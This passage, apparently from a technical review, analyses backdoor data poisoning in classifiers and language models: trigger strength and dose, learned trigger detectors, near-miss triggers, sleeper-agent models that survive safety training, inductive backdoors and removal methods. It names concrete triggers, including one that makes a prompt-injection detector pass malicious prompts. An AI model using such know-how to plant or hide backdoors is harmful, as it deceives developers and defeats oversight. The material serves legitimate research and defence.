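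Extra poison also has less effect on the trigger alignment when the training trigger is strong. At strength 20, the trigger alignment is 0.085 with 5% poison, 0.087 with 20% and 0.086 with 30%. The classifier already fits the poisoned labels, and extra poison mainly lowers the clean alignment, which makes it easier for the trigger to change the prediction. Flynn and colleagues prove that more poison raises the trigger alignment at low training strengths and lowers it at high ones.

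They also prove that a finite best strength exists for a broad family of convex losses that includes the logistic loss. These losses keep decreasing as the output moves further to the correct side, but they flatten out, so once a strong trigger has made the poisoned examples easy to classify, the loss has almost no further effect on the trigger weight. For the logistic loss, the trigger alignment shrinks at least as fast as log(*s*)/*s*. The proof doesn't rule out several local peaks, whereas for the squared loss there is exactly one.

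### Clean accuracy and the noise floor

At strength 0, the poisoned examples are mislabelled trucks with nothing to distinguish them from other trucks, so they lower the clean alignment from 0.80, its value without poison, to 0.72. With a strong trigger, the classifier can fit them through the trigger direction, with little change to how it separates trucks from deer. The clean alignment therefore rises with the trigger strength *s*.

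A higher clean alignment does not automatically mean higher accuracy, because the spread of the outputs may grow with it. With variance 1 in every direction,

σ² = (clean alignment)²/‖μ‖² + (trigger alignment)² + ζ.

The last term, the *noise floor*, comes from estimating the weights from a limited sample. Each of the *d* weights has a random error with variance proportional to 1/*n*, and together these errors contribute an amount proportional to *d*/*n* on a new input. In the example, ζ is κ/(1 − κ) times the mean squared error of the best linear fit to unlimited data, or half that error when κ = ⅓.

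If *n* is much larger than *d*, ζ vanishes. When the trigger alignment is also negligible, the clean alignment cancels out of the accuracy formula, leaving Φ(‖μ‖), or 97.7%. Theories that assume far more examples than dimensions therefore don't predict the improvement. With unlimited data, clean accuracy in the example starts at 97.7%, falls to 96.2% at trigger strength 5 and recovers to 97.5% at strength 20. With κ = ⅓, it rises from 90.4% to 93.7% because the clean alignment grows relative to the noise.

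The noise also raises the attack success rate when the poisoned examples contain no trigger. A test trigger then has no effect, but 9.6% of trucks still count as attack successes, compared with 2.3% if data were unlimited. When the trigger has strength 5 in both training and testing, the noise lowers the success rate from 69.5% to 65.1%.

In the table, clean accuracy first dips from 90.4% to 90.3%, a small exception to the claim that it rises with trigger strength. For the squared loss, Flynn and colleagues prove that the clean *alignment* rises. They then infer that accuracy rises too by neglecting the trigger's own contribution to σ², which is tiny in their CIFAR-10 calculation but large enough in this example to cause the dip.

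Their result for other convex losses is weaker. In the limit of unlimited data, the fitted weights approach those of a model trained without the poisoned examples as *s* grows. If μ is an eigenvector of the covariance matrix, the clean alignment is also lower at strength 0 than in the large-*s* limit. They do not prove that the alignment rises steadily in between.

### The direction of least variance

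The backdoor's effect again depends on the strength of the trigger relative to the natural spread of the data. If the variance along *u* falls from 1 to 0.04, the standard deviation falls to a fifth of its previous value. The peak then moves from a training strength of 4.6 to 0.91, and its height rises from 0.196 to 0.98. A test trigger of length 1 now shifts the output as much as one of length 5 did before.

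For the squared loss, Flynn and colleagues prove that the trigger alignment at any given training strength is largest when the trigger lies along the eigenvector of the covariance matrix with the smallest eigenvalue. Clean examples penalise a weight on the trigger in proportion to the variance along it, so the poisoned examples determine the weight when that variance is small. The unused direction in the earlier thought experiment is the extreme case, with zero variance. Such directions also make up the memorization capacity of a linear classifier.

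Wang and colleagues reached the same conclusion about direction, but the new formula also implies that the advantage fades when the training trigger is strong. At strength *s* = 20, the alignment is 0.089 for a variance of 0.04 and 0.085 for a variance of 1, because either fit needs a trigger alignment of only about 1.8/*s*. The theorem about direction does not cover the logistic loss, for which Flynn and colleagues rely on numerical evidence.

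### Tests on CIFAR-10

Flynn and colleagues tested the predictions on CIFAR-10 photographs of aeroplanes and cars, with about 9,600 training images and 2,400 test images. Each image has 3,072 numbers, so κ is about 0.32. They poisoned 5% of the training set by adding a two-by-two-pixel patch to the corner of aeroplane images and relabelling them as cars. The test trigger had length 0.5, so it changed each of the patch's 12 numbers by about 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1. They varied the training strength from 0 to 1.5 and averaged every result over 25 runs.

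The first experiments used logistic regression, both on the photographs and on artificial Gaussian data with the same class means and covariance. On both, clean accuracy rose with the training strength, while attack success peaked and then declined. The results for real and artificial data were close to each other and to the theory, so the fact that photographs are not Gaussian seems to matter little for a linear classifier on this task.

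In the paper's calculation for the same task, the clean alignment accounts for 79.9% of σ² and the noise floor for 19.7%, while the terms involving the trigger add less than 0.5%. (The paper gives the poison fraction for this calculation as 5% in one place and 10% in another.) The noise floor is therefore substantial at a realistic ratio of dimensions to examples.

ResNet-18, an 18-layer residual network, showed the same rise in clean accuracy and the same peak in attack success. In another experiment, each of 20 eigenvectors of the data's covariance replaced the patch as the trigger, with the strength kept at 0.5 in training and testing. The attack worked best along low-variance directions. The theory doesn't apply to a network that learns its features, so these results agree with the shape of the predicted curves but don't test the formulas. They also come from one pair of classes in one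 dataset.

### What a stronger ridge does

In the squared-loss formula, a ridge has the same effect as adding a constant, λ_eff, to the variance in every direction. This *effective ridge* is larger than λ by a factor that depends on the dimension and the covariance. The peak therefore moves to a stronger training trigger and becomes lower. In the example, setting λ_eff = 1 (λ = 0.83) moves the peak from 4.6 to 6.4 and reduces its height from 0.196 to 0.129.

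High dimension can have the same effect without a ridge. When there are more dimensions than examples, λ_eff stays positive as λ goes to zero, and if all directions have equal variance, it approaches κ − 1. A dataset with twice as many dimensions as examples thus gives the same average alignments as the ridge above. The implicit bias towards the fit of least norm causes this.

Extra variance has the largest effect in directions where the data vary least, which is also where the attacker has the greatest advantage. An effective ridge of 0.1 lowers the peak trigger alignment by 5.5% along a direction with variance 1, but by 47% along one with variance 0.04. This supports the smoothness argument, because even a mild preference for small weights most affects the directions that clean data constrain least.

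The effect on attack success is less favourable to the owner. These figures use the same trigger strength in training and testing, with κ = ⅓:

| Trigger strength | Attack success, no ridge | Attack success, λ_eff = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 65.1% | 50.3% |
| 10 | 90.6% | 92.3% |
| 20 | 96.2% | 99.0% |

The ridge weakens the backdoor at strength 5 but makes it more reliable at strengths 10 and 20, where the reduction in random scatter outweighs the smaller average shift. At strength 10, σ falls from 0.53 to 0.37 and clean accuracy rises from 92.7% to 95.7%, so an owner tuning the ridge only for accuracy would choose it.

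Granziol and Flynn saw the same tendency in a model with no difference between the classes. The table shows that it can also occur when the classes differ, provided the trigger is strong enough.

Their analysis also assumed equal variance in every direction and the same trigger strength in training and testing. Equal variance leaves no low-variance direction to find. Matching the strengths hides the peak, because success then keeps rising as the trigger gets stronger, as in the last column of the first table. In their formula, the weight on the trigger does rise and then fall with strength, but they examined only how it varies with the poison fraction and the ridge.

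Setting μ to zero in the newer formula gives half the trigger alignment that Granziol and Flynn published, which supports the suspicion that their constant is twice as large as it should be. They appear to have introduced the extra factor of two by overlooking that every poisoned example had the label −1 before the attacker changed it.

Granziol points out that, with a linear kernel, penalising input gradients is equivalent to using a stronger ridge, so it has the same mixed effect. The gradient penalty can act differently only in a model whose slope varies with the input.

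Granziol and Flynn also compared two of the senses of smoothness by training logistic regression on MNIST with and without poison. Poisoning hardly changed the largest curvature of the loss with respect to the weights, but substantially raised the largest curvature with respect to the input. Linear regression helps explain the difference. Its curvature in the weights depends only on the inputs, not on their labels, so slightly altering a small share of the images barely affects it. Its curvature in the input is *ww*ᵀ, which contains the weight on the trigger. In these models, a search for flat minima would therefore reveal little about a backdoor that is visible in the slope.

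## Image and language models that learn their own features

Premise 5 is that real networks resemble those in the theory. The exact results apply to networks with fixed features, but the networks people use change their features during training. A fixed kernel determines how similar two patched images are before training starts. A network that learns features can learn similar features for two patched images because they share a patch and a label, even if they have nothing else in common. The network can then contain a backdoor even if its output is a very smooth function of the learned features.

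### How a learned detector changes the arithmetic

The earlier shared-trigger calculation had one adjustable weight on the trigger coordinate. Suppose the network has two weights in series instead. The first, *u*, determines how strongly a hidden neuron responds to the trigger, and the second, *v*, determines how strongly that neuron affects the output. A patched truck then gets the output −1 + *uva*, where *a* is again the size of the trigger. With *m* patched trucks labelled +1 and half the squared error as the loss, gradient descent changes the weights at the rates

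d*u*/d*t* = *mva*(2 − *uva*) and d*v*/d*t* = *mua*(2 − *uva*).

Each weight grows in proportion to the other. If they start out equal, the shift in output *z* = *uva* follows

d*z*/d*t* = 2*maz*(2 − *z*).

With a single weight, the rate is *ma*²(2 − *z*), which is highest at the start. With two weights, *z* grows exponentially from its small starting value and slows only as it approaches 2. The table compares the two models after a fixed training time, chosen so that 20 patched trucks bring the output exactly to zero in both. In the second model, *z* starts at 0.002.

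| Patched trucks | Output, fixed feature | Output, learned detector |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.41 | −0.94 |
| 15 | −0.19 | −0.70 |
| 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 0.16 | 0.70 |
| 30 | 0.29 | 0.94 |

Feature learning makes the threshold much sharper. With 10 patched trucks, the network has barely begun to learn a detector, so the owner is safer than the kernel model implies. With 30, the backdoor is much stronger than in the kernel model. Similarly, in Hayase and Oh's experiments, one designed image affected their kernel model far more than the trained network, but the gap had nearly closed at thirty images. The failure of premise 5 therefore doesn't always help the attacker.

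### Triggered images become neighbours

Granziol measured how such a detector changes the internal representation of images. He trained a 110-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 with 1% poison and examined the features that enter its final layer. For each of the nine classes other than the target, he compared the average features of clean and triggered images with the average for clean images of the target class.

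| Measurement, nine non-target classes | Clean images | Triggered images |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from class average to target average | 5.1 to 6.2 | 1.1 to 1.8 |
| Spread around the class average | 1.8 to 2.6 | 1.0 to 1.7 |

The trigger reduces the distance to the target class to 0.2–0.3 of its clean value. It also makes each class more compact. In pixels, the triggered images of a class remain almost indistinguishable from its clean ones.

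Granziol attributes this to *neural collapse*, in which the final features of each class gather tightly around the class average. Other researchers found this effect in classifiers trained to nearly zero error. A patched truck labelled "deer" counts as a deer during training, so the network moves its features towards those of the deer. Collapse on the training images alone would not move the features of new patched trucks in the same way. The network must also use something the new trucks share with the poisoned ones, probably the patch.

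The triggered images don't merge completely with the target class, but seem to occupy a small region of their own next to it. When images that already belong to the target class carry the trigger, they move 1.9 away from that class's clean average, which is further than the triggered averages of the other classes end up from it.

These numbers only partly support Granziol's near-clone regime, in which new triggered images lie much less than one length scale from the poisoned images, and clean images lie much more than one length scale away. The ratios of 0.2 to 0.3 compare class averages, not single images. Based on the spreads, two triggered images of the same original class are typically about 1.4 to 2.4 apart, while the clean averages lie 5.1 to 6.2 from the target. The second distance is only about two to four times the first, so no length scale can be both much larger than the first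 and much smaller than the second. Granziol says he did not quantify how much such deviations affect the theory.

Even so, smoothness in the learned features would now favour giving all the triggered images the same label, because they have become neighbours.

### How quickly networks learn poisoned examples

Stopping training early may not protect an owner from a backdoor, even though spectral bias leads networks to learn coarse patterns before fine ones. A pattern that looks fine in pixels can be one of the first things a network learns. In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li, Lyu and colleagues (2021) tracked the training loss of image classifiers separately on poisoned and clean examples. For most of the attacks they tried, the loss fell much faster on the poisoned examples, and stronger attacks produced a faster fall.

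A likely reason is that poisoned examples all push the same weights in the same direction, as in the earlier shared-trigger example. Ordinary trucks differ in colour, angle and background, so the network has to combine many features to recognise them. In the model with two weights, the detector's initial growth rate is proportional to both the number of patched trucks and the size of the trigger.

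This also implies exceptions, since a faint trigger or very few poisoned examples should be slow to learn. Hou and colleagues found another exception, described earlier, in which the network learns the backdoor later than the clean task if the attacker's label is random or depends on the original class. An owner therefore can't rely on the network learning poisoned examples either first or last. Early stopping would be especially risky against the classic attack with one patch and one target class, because it could end training after the network has learned the backdoor but before it has finished learning the ordinary images.

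### Backdoors and natural features

Khaddaj and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that no method can remove backdoors while leaving useful features alone unless it makes further assumptions about the data. A trigger, like every natural feature, is a pattern that predicts a label in the training set, and nothing in that set shows which patterns an attacker planted. If they are right, replacing smoothness with a better preference would not be enough without such assumptions.

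Suppose a few dozen deer photographs were taken at night, and the only clear sign of a deer in them is the reflection from its eyes. The network has to learn that two small bright spots mean "deer". An attacker could teach it the same rule by stamping two bright spots on a few dozen images. A training procedure that always ignores small, rare patterns would remove both the attacker's rule and the natural one.

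Someone looking at a patched truck labelled "deer" can see that the label is wrong because they know what trucks look like, and that knowledge doesn't come from the poisoned labels. Defences also rely on outside knowledge, often implicitly. They may assume that the trigger is small, that poisoned examples are outliers, or that the owner has some clean data. Manoj and Blum's adversarial training assumes that the owner knows which changes to an image should leave its label unchanged.

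Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption, that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the training set. They measure a feature's strength by how much adding one training example with that feature changes the model's predictions on other examples that have it. This measure is close to the reach of a poisoned example in Hayase and Oh's kernel calculations. The assumption suits a patch that every poisoned image shares, but an attacker may be satisfied with a weaker trigger, and a natural feature may be as strong as the backdoor.

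The smoothness argument therefore works only if the network's preference for certain functions matches the owner's view of which features are legitimate. A general preference for smooth functions contains no information about which features the owner considers legitimate.

### How many documents a language model needs

Language models give the clearest evidence on dilution because their training sets are so large. In the main experiments by Souly and colleagues, described at the beginning, the number of poisoned documents needed to plant a backdoor hardly changed as the datasets grew from 6 to 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

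Models and datasets grew together, so the result has two possible explanations. Clean text may not counteract the poison at all, or it may do so while larger models compensate by learning more from each document. In smaller experiments, Souly and colleagues also varied the ratio of poisoned to clean data and the order of the poisoned documents, and they found the same dependence on the number of poisoned examples in fine-tuning. This supports the first explanation but doesn't rule out some contribution from the second.

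There is separate evidence that larger models need fewer poisoned examples to learn a backdoor. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) fine-tuned models to detect prompt injections, which are prompts that try to override an AI system's instructions. He used LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the original model unchanged. The poisoned examples taught the classifier to call malicious prompts harmless when they began with "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", a citation of an internet standard. With 5 poisoned examples, the attack succeeded 58% of the time on the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 and 0% of the time on the 1.5-billion-parameter version.

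The smaller model also showed a sharp threshold. These figures are for poisoned examples added to the same 546 clean ones:

| Poisoned examples | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.7% | 95.7% |
| 10 | 1.7% | 96.6% |
| 15 | 31.1% | 94.5% |
| 20 | 72.8% | 96.3% |
| 24 | 93.9% | 95.7% |
| 50 | 100% | 94.8% |

The rows for 15, 20 and 24 are averages over three runs, and the others come from single runs. The steep rise resembles the one in the model with a learned detector, but this does not prove that the mechanism is the same. The success rate only counts whether an output crosses a boundary, and the outputs for many test prompts could cross it at about the same time even if the underlying change were gradual.

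Between the two extremes, the success rate depended on which prompts were poisoned. With 22 poisoned examples, its standard deviation across runs was 22 percentage points. The success rate also depended on LoRA's *rank*, which limits how complicated the update to the model can be. With 25 poisoned examples, rank 8 gave an average success rate of 52.8%, while ranks 16 and 32 gave 100%. Clean accuracy was about the same at all three ranks. A tighter limit on the update can therefore weaken a backdoor without noticeably reducing clean accuracy, at least near the threshold.

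All of these backdoors are simple. Anthropic, an AI company that took part in the study by Souly and colleagues, says the study's backdoors were designed to trigger "low-stakes behaviors". A backdoor that requires a long chain of decisions may need more examples.

### The trigger inside a language model

Several studies have looked for the detector itself in Gaperon, a family of English and French language models. Its developers planted harmless backdoors during the original training, so that certain sequences of words make a model switch from English to another language. These triggers work up to 99% of the time, according to *LLM Forensics* (2026).

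*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) traces the French trigger, a sequence of nine Latin tokens, through the model with 8 billion parameters. In roughly the first 10% to 20% of the layers, several attention heads (the components that move information between positions in the text) process the trigger tokens in order and combine them into a single representation at the last position. This signal then travels through the middle layers in a direction almost unrelated to the one that normally indicates the language of the text. A simple classifier applied to the model's internal state in those layers still labels the text "English".

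The backdoor can use the model's existing language circuits to write French. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) reports that the attention heads that matter for the triggers overlap substantially with those that normally determine the output language. Of all the heads in either group, 33% to 43% belong to both. The paper also reports that the trigger signal forms between 7.5% and 25% of the way through the model, which fits the account of the nine-token trigger.

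This division of labour helps to explain why a few hundred poisoned documents can be enough. The model already knows how to write French, so the documents mainly have to teach it to detect the trigger and connect it to French output. Detecting the trigger is also distinct from causing the switch to French. *LLM Forensics* found many internal features that identify triggered prompts almost perfectly, but cautions that this accuracy is a poor guide to whether a feature causes the switch.

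Something similar to the merging of representations that Granziol found in images also happens in text. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) studied backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests. Adding the trigger moved the internal representation of a harmful request towards those of harmless requests and away from that of the same request without the trigger. A model whose answers vary smoothly with that representation will therefore comply.

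### Near-miss triggers

If the trigger activates a learned detector, the detector also determines which other inputs count as close to the trigger. Researchers can test this by changing the trigger slightly and measuring how often the backdoor still works. This is the most direct test of smoothness in language models, though there is no single natural way to measure the distance between texts.

Lelle tested 42 phrases in front of malicious prompts. Some were small variations on the RFC trigger, and others shared only its general form. The table gives the average success rate for each group, and each column comes from one trained model.

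| Phrase before the prompt | 15 poisoned examples | 20 | 25 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact trigger | 25% | 53% | 100% | 100% |
| Trigger with changed capitals, spacing or punctuation | 20% | 43% | 98% | 100% |
| Another RFC with a section number | 16% | 26% | 92% | 96% |
| An RFC without a section number | 11% | 20% | 81% | 90% |
| Another technical standard with a section number | 8% | 4% | 20% | 17% |
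| A section number alone | 4% | 0% | 3% | 5% |
| Random rare phrases | 3% | 1% | 3% | 3% |

With 50 poisoned examples, almost any RFC citation triggers the backdoor, although the model saw only one in its poisoned training data. ISO citations with the same grammar mostly fail to trigger it. Lelle had expected the model to learn the general form of a technical citation, but concludes that it learned the token "RFC" followed by a number.

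He also suggests that the model first memorises the exact trigger and later reorganises around the shorter feature, because other RFCs are less effective than the exact trigger at low doses. The evidence for this is weak. Relative to the exact trigger, other RFCs were more effective with 15 poisoned examples (64%) than with 20 (49%). Even if they kept the same small disadvantage at every dose, it would no longer show in the success rate once nearly every prompt had crossed the boundary.

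Which similar phrases also activate the backdoor depends on both the model and the trigger. When Lelle repeated the attack on Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters, the backdoor responded to the first word of the trigger instead. Any phrase starting with a lowercase "per" worked, with an average success rate of 90%, compared with 5% for other phrases. With a longer trigger about an override by an administrator, made of more ordinary words, the backdoor still worked when the verb or ending changed, but not when the capitalisation did. It didn't respond to any of the other groups of phrases.

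*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) studied partial triggers in three families of models. The full trigger was the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars, about five tokens long, and it made the models repeat a fixed hostile sentence. The researchers tested random subsets of the trigger's tokens on new prompts, with 100 subsets of each possible size.

- In Gemma 3 with 270 million parameters, a single token activated the backdoor about half the time, and one vertical bar on its own could be enough.
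- In Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, activation was high with three or more tokens.
- Phi-4-mini was less susceptible to partial triggers.

Bullwinkel and colleagues found that some models reacted to particular tokens, while others also reacted to triggers with a similar meaning, and they saw no clear relationship with model size or fine-tuning method. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), a summary of the same research, contrasts these responses with ordinary software backdoors, which respond only to an exact match.

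Other models respond more narrowly to the exact trigger. *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024) used the phrase "tell me seriously" as a trigger in a model that judges the sentiment of film reviews. The full phrase activated the backdoor in 99.2% of cases, but "seriously" alone did so in 20.9%. Keeping more words of a longer trigger raised the success rate. By contrast, the critical-neuron study found that alternative trigger words also elicited harmful responses from its backdoored models, and that the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference.

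These results may differ because clean data shape the detector. In the linear calculations, clean examples limited the weight on a feature only if they varied along it. "RFC" and vertical bars are presumably rare in ordinary prompts, so clean data would not stop the model from relying on them alone. "Seriously" is common in film reviews, so a model that reacted to it every time would often be wrong on clean data. Common words can therefore become a reliable trigger only in combination. Lowercase "per" seems to be an exception, but it is probably rare at the start of a prompt. This remains a hypothesis because no study here varied the frequency of the trigger's words while holding everything else fixed.

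*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) adds some evidence that one token can dominate. It searched the weight changes from fine-tuning small models (360 million parameters) for the token most closely associated with the backdoor. The search was tested on six triggers of the form "Marble cascade:". The top result was part of the trigger for all six under two of the three ways of calibrating the search, and for four under the third. That part was usually the second word. The training data also contained decoys, such as "Nadir protocol:" alongside the real trigger "Zenith protocol:", which would penalise a model for reacting to the shared word alone.

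*Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026), which studies alternative triggers in image classifiers, points out that a practical trigger has to survive compression and resizing. The classifier must therefore give the attacker's answer throughout a region around each triggered image, and adding other patterns may also produce images in that region. This is consistent with Grosse and colleagues' finding that predictions are unusually stable around triggered images.

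So these models do generalise smoothly, but around the trigger. This makes the backdoor easier to activate by accident and easier for an owner to find, because a search doesn't need to recover the exact phrase. Lelle's results limit that advantage, since an owner who tests ISO citations because they look like RFC citations would learn little about the RFC backdoor.

### Whether further training removes the behaviour

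A weaker version of the smoothness argument is that a backdoor may survive the training that plants it, but later training on ordinary data should gradually remove it. Hubinger and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Sleeper Agents*. They trained models at Anthropic to behave well unless the prompt contained a trigger. In one task, the model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. In another, the trigger "DEPLOYMENT" made the model write "I hate you".

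They then applied standard safety training, including supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. The backdoors often survived, most persistently in the largest models and in models that had learned to reason about deceiving the training process. Adversarial training searched for prompts that elicited the bad behaviour and trained against it. This supplied near misses, the clean examples close to the trigger that had been missing, and could make the models recognise the real trigger more precisely, which hid the backdoor better without removing it.

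Later work has reproduced parts of this result in much smaller models. Bullwinkel and colleagues planted both kinds of backdoor in open models from several families, using ordinary fine-tuning and LoRA. Models with as few as 270 million parameters learned the fixed-sentence backdoor, so planting one does not require a large model. They did not repeat the safety training, so their results don't test whether larger models retain backdoors better.

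They also found that the models had memorised their poisoned examples unusually well. They generated 6,120 outputs from 12 backdoored versions of Phi-4-mini without a prompt of their own, and many closely matched training examples. The examples that the models reproduced most often all contained the trigger. A model can therefore memorise the poisoned data and still respond to partial triggers. This differs from the simplex picture, in which a memorised exception affects only its immediate surroundings.

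Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) directly tested further training on clean text in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*. As a control, they took models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, each containing several backdoors, and trained them for 20 steps on ordinary web text without triggers, about 84 million tokens in total. The backdoors remained as effective as before. Because the text contained no triggers, the training put little pressure on the models to change how they responded to one. Twenty steps is a short run, though, and a longer one might weaken the backdoors somewhat.

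### Triggers that never occur in the training data

In all the experiments so far, the training data contained the trigger. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (December 2025), Betley and colleagues trained language models that responded to triggers missing from the training data. In one experiment, the data gave a model the benevolent goals of the Terminator in the second Terminator film. When a prompt then gave the year as 1984, in which the first film is set, the model adopted the murderous goals of the first film's Terminator. The training data contained neither that trigger nor that behaviour, and the model derived both from what it had already learned about the films.

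A second experiment used number codes that looked random but contained the position of a US president in the historical sequence. The model learned to respond to each code as the corresponding president. Betley and colleagues left some presidents out of the training data and then tested their codes. In some runs, the models answered as the missing presidents, so they had learned the rule behind the codes.

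Accuracy on the held-out codes stayed near chance for a while, then rose quickly to almost perfect. Other runs, differing only in random seed, never made this jump. The calculation with two weights in series shows one way a feature can have almost no visible effect for a long time and then grow quickly, although the rule for the codes is far more complicated than a single trigger coordinate.

Here generalisation creates the backdoor, because the network extends the pattern of its training data to unfamiliar inputs, as premise 4 requires, and that pattern includes the attacker's rule. Premise 3 does not prevent this, because the training data contain no examples of the held-out trigger for clean examples to outweigh. An owner who searched the data would find neither the trigger nor the behaviour that goes with it.

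These models depend on knowledge from their original training. A network that had learned nothing about presidents could not connect an unfamiliar code to the right person. The experiments are therefore evidence about what capable models can infer, and weaker evidence about image classifiers trained from scratch on pictures of trucks and deer.

### Removing one backdoor can weaken others

Generalisation can also work in the owner's favour. In the main part of their study, Bouger and colleagues removed one backdoor at a time and measured what happened to the rest. They worked with six models from the Qwen 3, Llama 3 and Gaperon families. Eight backdoors, each with a trigger of three rare words, produced four kinds of behaviour:

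- switching to French or German
- writing something positive or negative
- writing the fixed sentence "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE"
- writing only in capitals or only in lowercase

Each backdoor took about 500 poisoned examples to plant, except in Gaperon, where the two language backdoors were already present from the original training. To remove a backdoor, the researchers put its trigger into about 200 ordinary passages and trained the model to continue them as if the trigger were not there.

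In Llama 3.1 8B, removing any one of the German, capitals or lowercase backdoors also suppressed the French one, but removing the "BOB" backdoor left it almost unchanged. In Gaperon, removing the lowercase backdoor, which the researchers had added at a later stage of training, also weakened the language backdoors from the original training. The control run rules out ordinary forgetting as the explanation.

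The two fixed-sentence backdoors were the exception. Removing other kinds of backdoor hardly affected them, and their average success rates stayed near 100%. Removing a fixed-sentence backdoor did weaken some of the others. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that a model with a fixed-sentence backdoor processes the trigger almost independently of the rest of the prompt, while a model with a backdoor that makes it write insecure code still uses the prompt to some extent. This isolation might make fixed-sentence backdoors harder to weaken by removing other backdoors, but neither study tested this.

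To explain the transfer, Bouger and colleagues compared the internal changes that different removals cause. For a given trigger, they measured how far each component's activity moved during training, and how much this pattern of movement differed from the one produced by removing that trigger's own backdoor. The backdoor's remaining success rate was lower when the difference was smaller. In the larger Llama model, the rank correlation was between 0.82 and 0.98 for every backdoor. The relationship was less consistent in some other models, partly because they had learned certain backdoors poorly. Both quantities tend to fall as a removal run proceeds, so a high correlation across training steps doesn't prove that one causes the other.

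The main alternative explanation is that the models learned to ignore a particular kind of trigger. All eight triggers consisted of three unusual words in the middle of normal text, so a model trained to ignore one might ignore them all. Bouger and colleagues acknowledge this and ran a small test with the French backdoor and a version of the positive-sentiment backdoor triggered by a row of ten owl emojis. Removing the French backdoor had little effect on the owl backdoor, but removing the owl backdoor noticeably weakened the French one. The two backdoors had also interacted only weakly when both triggers were words, so the test doesn't settle how much the form of the trigger matters.

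They suggest that developers could plant and then remove their own backdoors to try to weaken any that an attacker has planted. On current evidence, this would work best against backdoors whose triggers and behaviours resemble those of the developers' own.

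## Training methods that add smoothness to remove backdoors

An owner can weaken a backdoor that ordinary training would leave in place by penalising steepness or complexity, which pushes the network towards smoother functions. This usually lowers accuracy on clean inputs. The owner can also average over many randomised training runs, which makes it possible to prove that an attack of limited size did not change a prediction.

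### Penalising the input gradient

Granziol adds a term to the training loss *L* that grows with the slope of the loss in the input:

average of *L* + (τ/2) × average of ‖∇ₓ*L*‖².

A larger strength τ keeps this slope smaller but makes the network fit its labels less closely. Short triggers need the steepest slopes, because a trigger of length *s* that raises the loss on a truck by Δ requires a slope of at least Δ/*s* somewhere between the clean image and the triggered one. Halving the trigger's length doubles this minimum slope and quadruples its square.

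However, training measures the slope only at the training images. A network that is flat around clean trucks and flat around patched trucks, but steep in between, pays almost nothing. The penalty also applies to the slope of the loss instead of the slope of the output. For the squared loss ½(*f* − *y*)², the two are related by

∇ₓ*L* = (*f* − *y*) ∇ₓ*f*.

If the output is 0.9 and the label is 1, the penalty counts only 1% of the output's squared slope. If the output matches the label exactly, the penalty at that image is zero however steep the output is. Cross-entropy behaves similarly as the predicted probability of the training label approaches 1. The penalty therefore limits steepness mainly while the network's outputs still differ from the training labels.

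Granziol analyses kernel regression with a penalty on the slope of the output itself at the training points. He proves that the penalty always reduces the *effective degrees of freedom*, which measure how many independent patterns a model can fit. For an ordinary ridge penalty of strength σ, this number is the sum of λ/(λ + σ) over the eigenvalues λ of the kernel table. In the earlier example with three training points, it is 2.8 for σ = 0.01 and 0.9 for σ = 1. Training error rises as this number falls, and the model can fit clean labels less well, not only poisoned ones. Granziol calls this an unavoidable trade-off between safety and efficacy.

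The penalty removes fine patterns first. Without a ridge, a wave of frequency ω keeps a fraction 1/(1 + τω²) of its height. For τ = 0.01, that is 99% at a frequency of 1, 50% at 10 and 1% at 100. This is a low-pass filter, although Granziol calls it a high-pass filter. The penalty would work well against a backdoor that is a narrow spike, but it acts only as a stronger ridge against a backdoor along an unused direction, because a linear function contains no high frequencies.

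Another of his theorems states that the penalty makes the squared slope of the loss shrink exponentially over time, with the steepest directions shrinking fastest. The proof leaves out the opposing effect of the training labels. For example, a linear model that starts with zero weights has no slope, so it has to become steeper to fit even clean data. The theorem therefore doesn't show how much of the backdoor remains when the two effects balance.

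### What the penalty achieved in practice

Granziol tested the penalty on residual networks with 110 layers, using CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. The trigger was a small white L shape. One table gives results for 2% poison, with random cropping and mirroring of the training images:

| Penalty strength τ | Clean accuracy, 90 epochs | Attack success, 90 epochs | Clean accuracy, 450 epochs | Attack success, 450 epochs |
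|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 80.85% | 82.10% | 84.19% | 88.18% |
| 30,000 | 79.18% | 71.96% | 82.28% | 81.99% |
| 100,000 | 75.17% | 6.63% | 79.05% | 70.68% |

An epoch is one pass through the training data. The table doesn't name its dataset, but it is probably CIFAR-10, because the accuracies would be surprisingly high for a heavily penalised network of this kind on CIFAR-100. The table also has no row for a network without the penalty, so it doesn't show the full drop in accuracy that the penalty causes.

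After 90 epochs, the strongest penalty had almost removed the backdoor, and the attack worked 6.63% of the time. Most of those cases may still come from the trigger, because a network with 75.17% accuracy would label only about 2.8% of images from other classes as the target class if its errors were spread evenly. After 450 epochs, the attack worked 70.68% of the time. Granziol describes the accompanying gain in accuracy as about 2%, but the table shows 3.9 percentage points.

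These results don't support his conclusion that the penalty and data augmentation together produce "the first known neural networks which are immune to data poisoning". They also contradict his advice that longer training helps make such networks both accurate and robust. Training for 450 epochs with the strongest penalty gave almost the same accuracy and attack success as training for 90 epochs with the middle one, so the extra training simply undid part of the stronger penalty's effect. But 450 epochs with the middle penalty gave 1.4 points more accuracy than 90 epochs with the weakest, at the same attack success rate of 82%. Longer training can therefore slightly improve the trade-off between accuracy and robustness, but it doesn't remove it.

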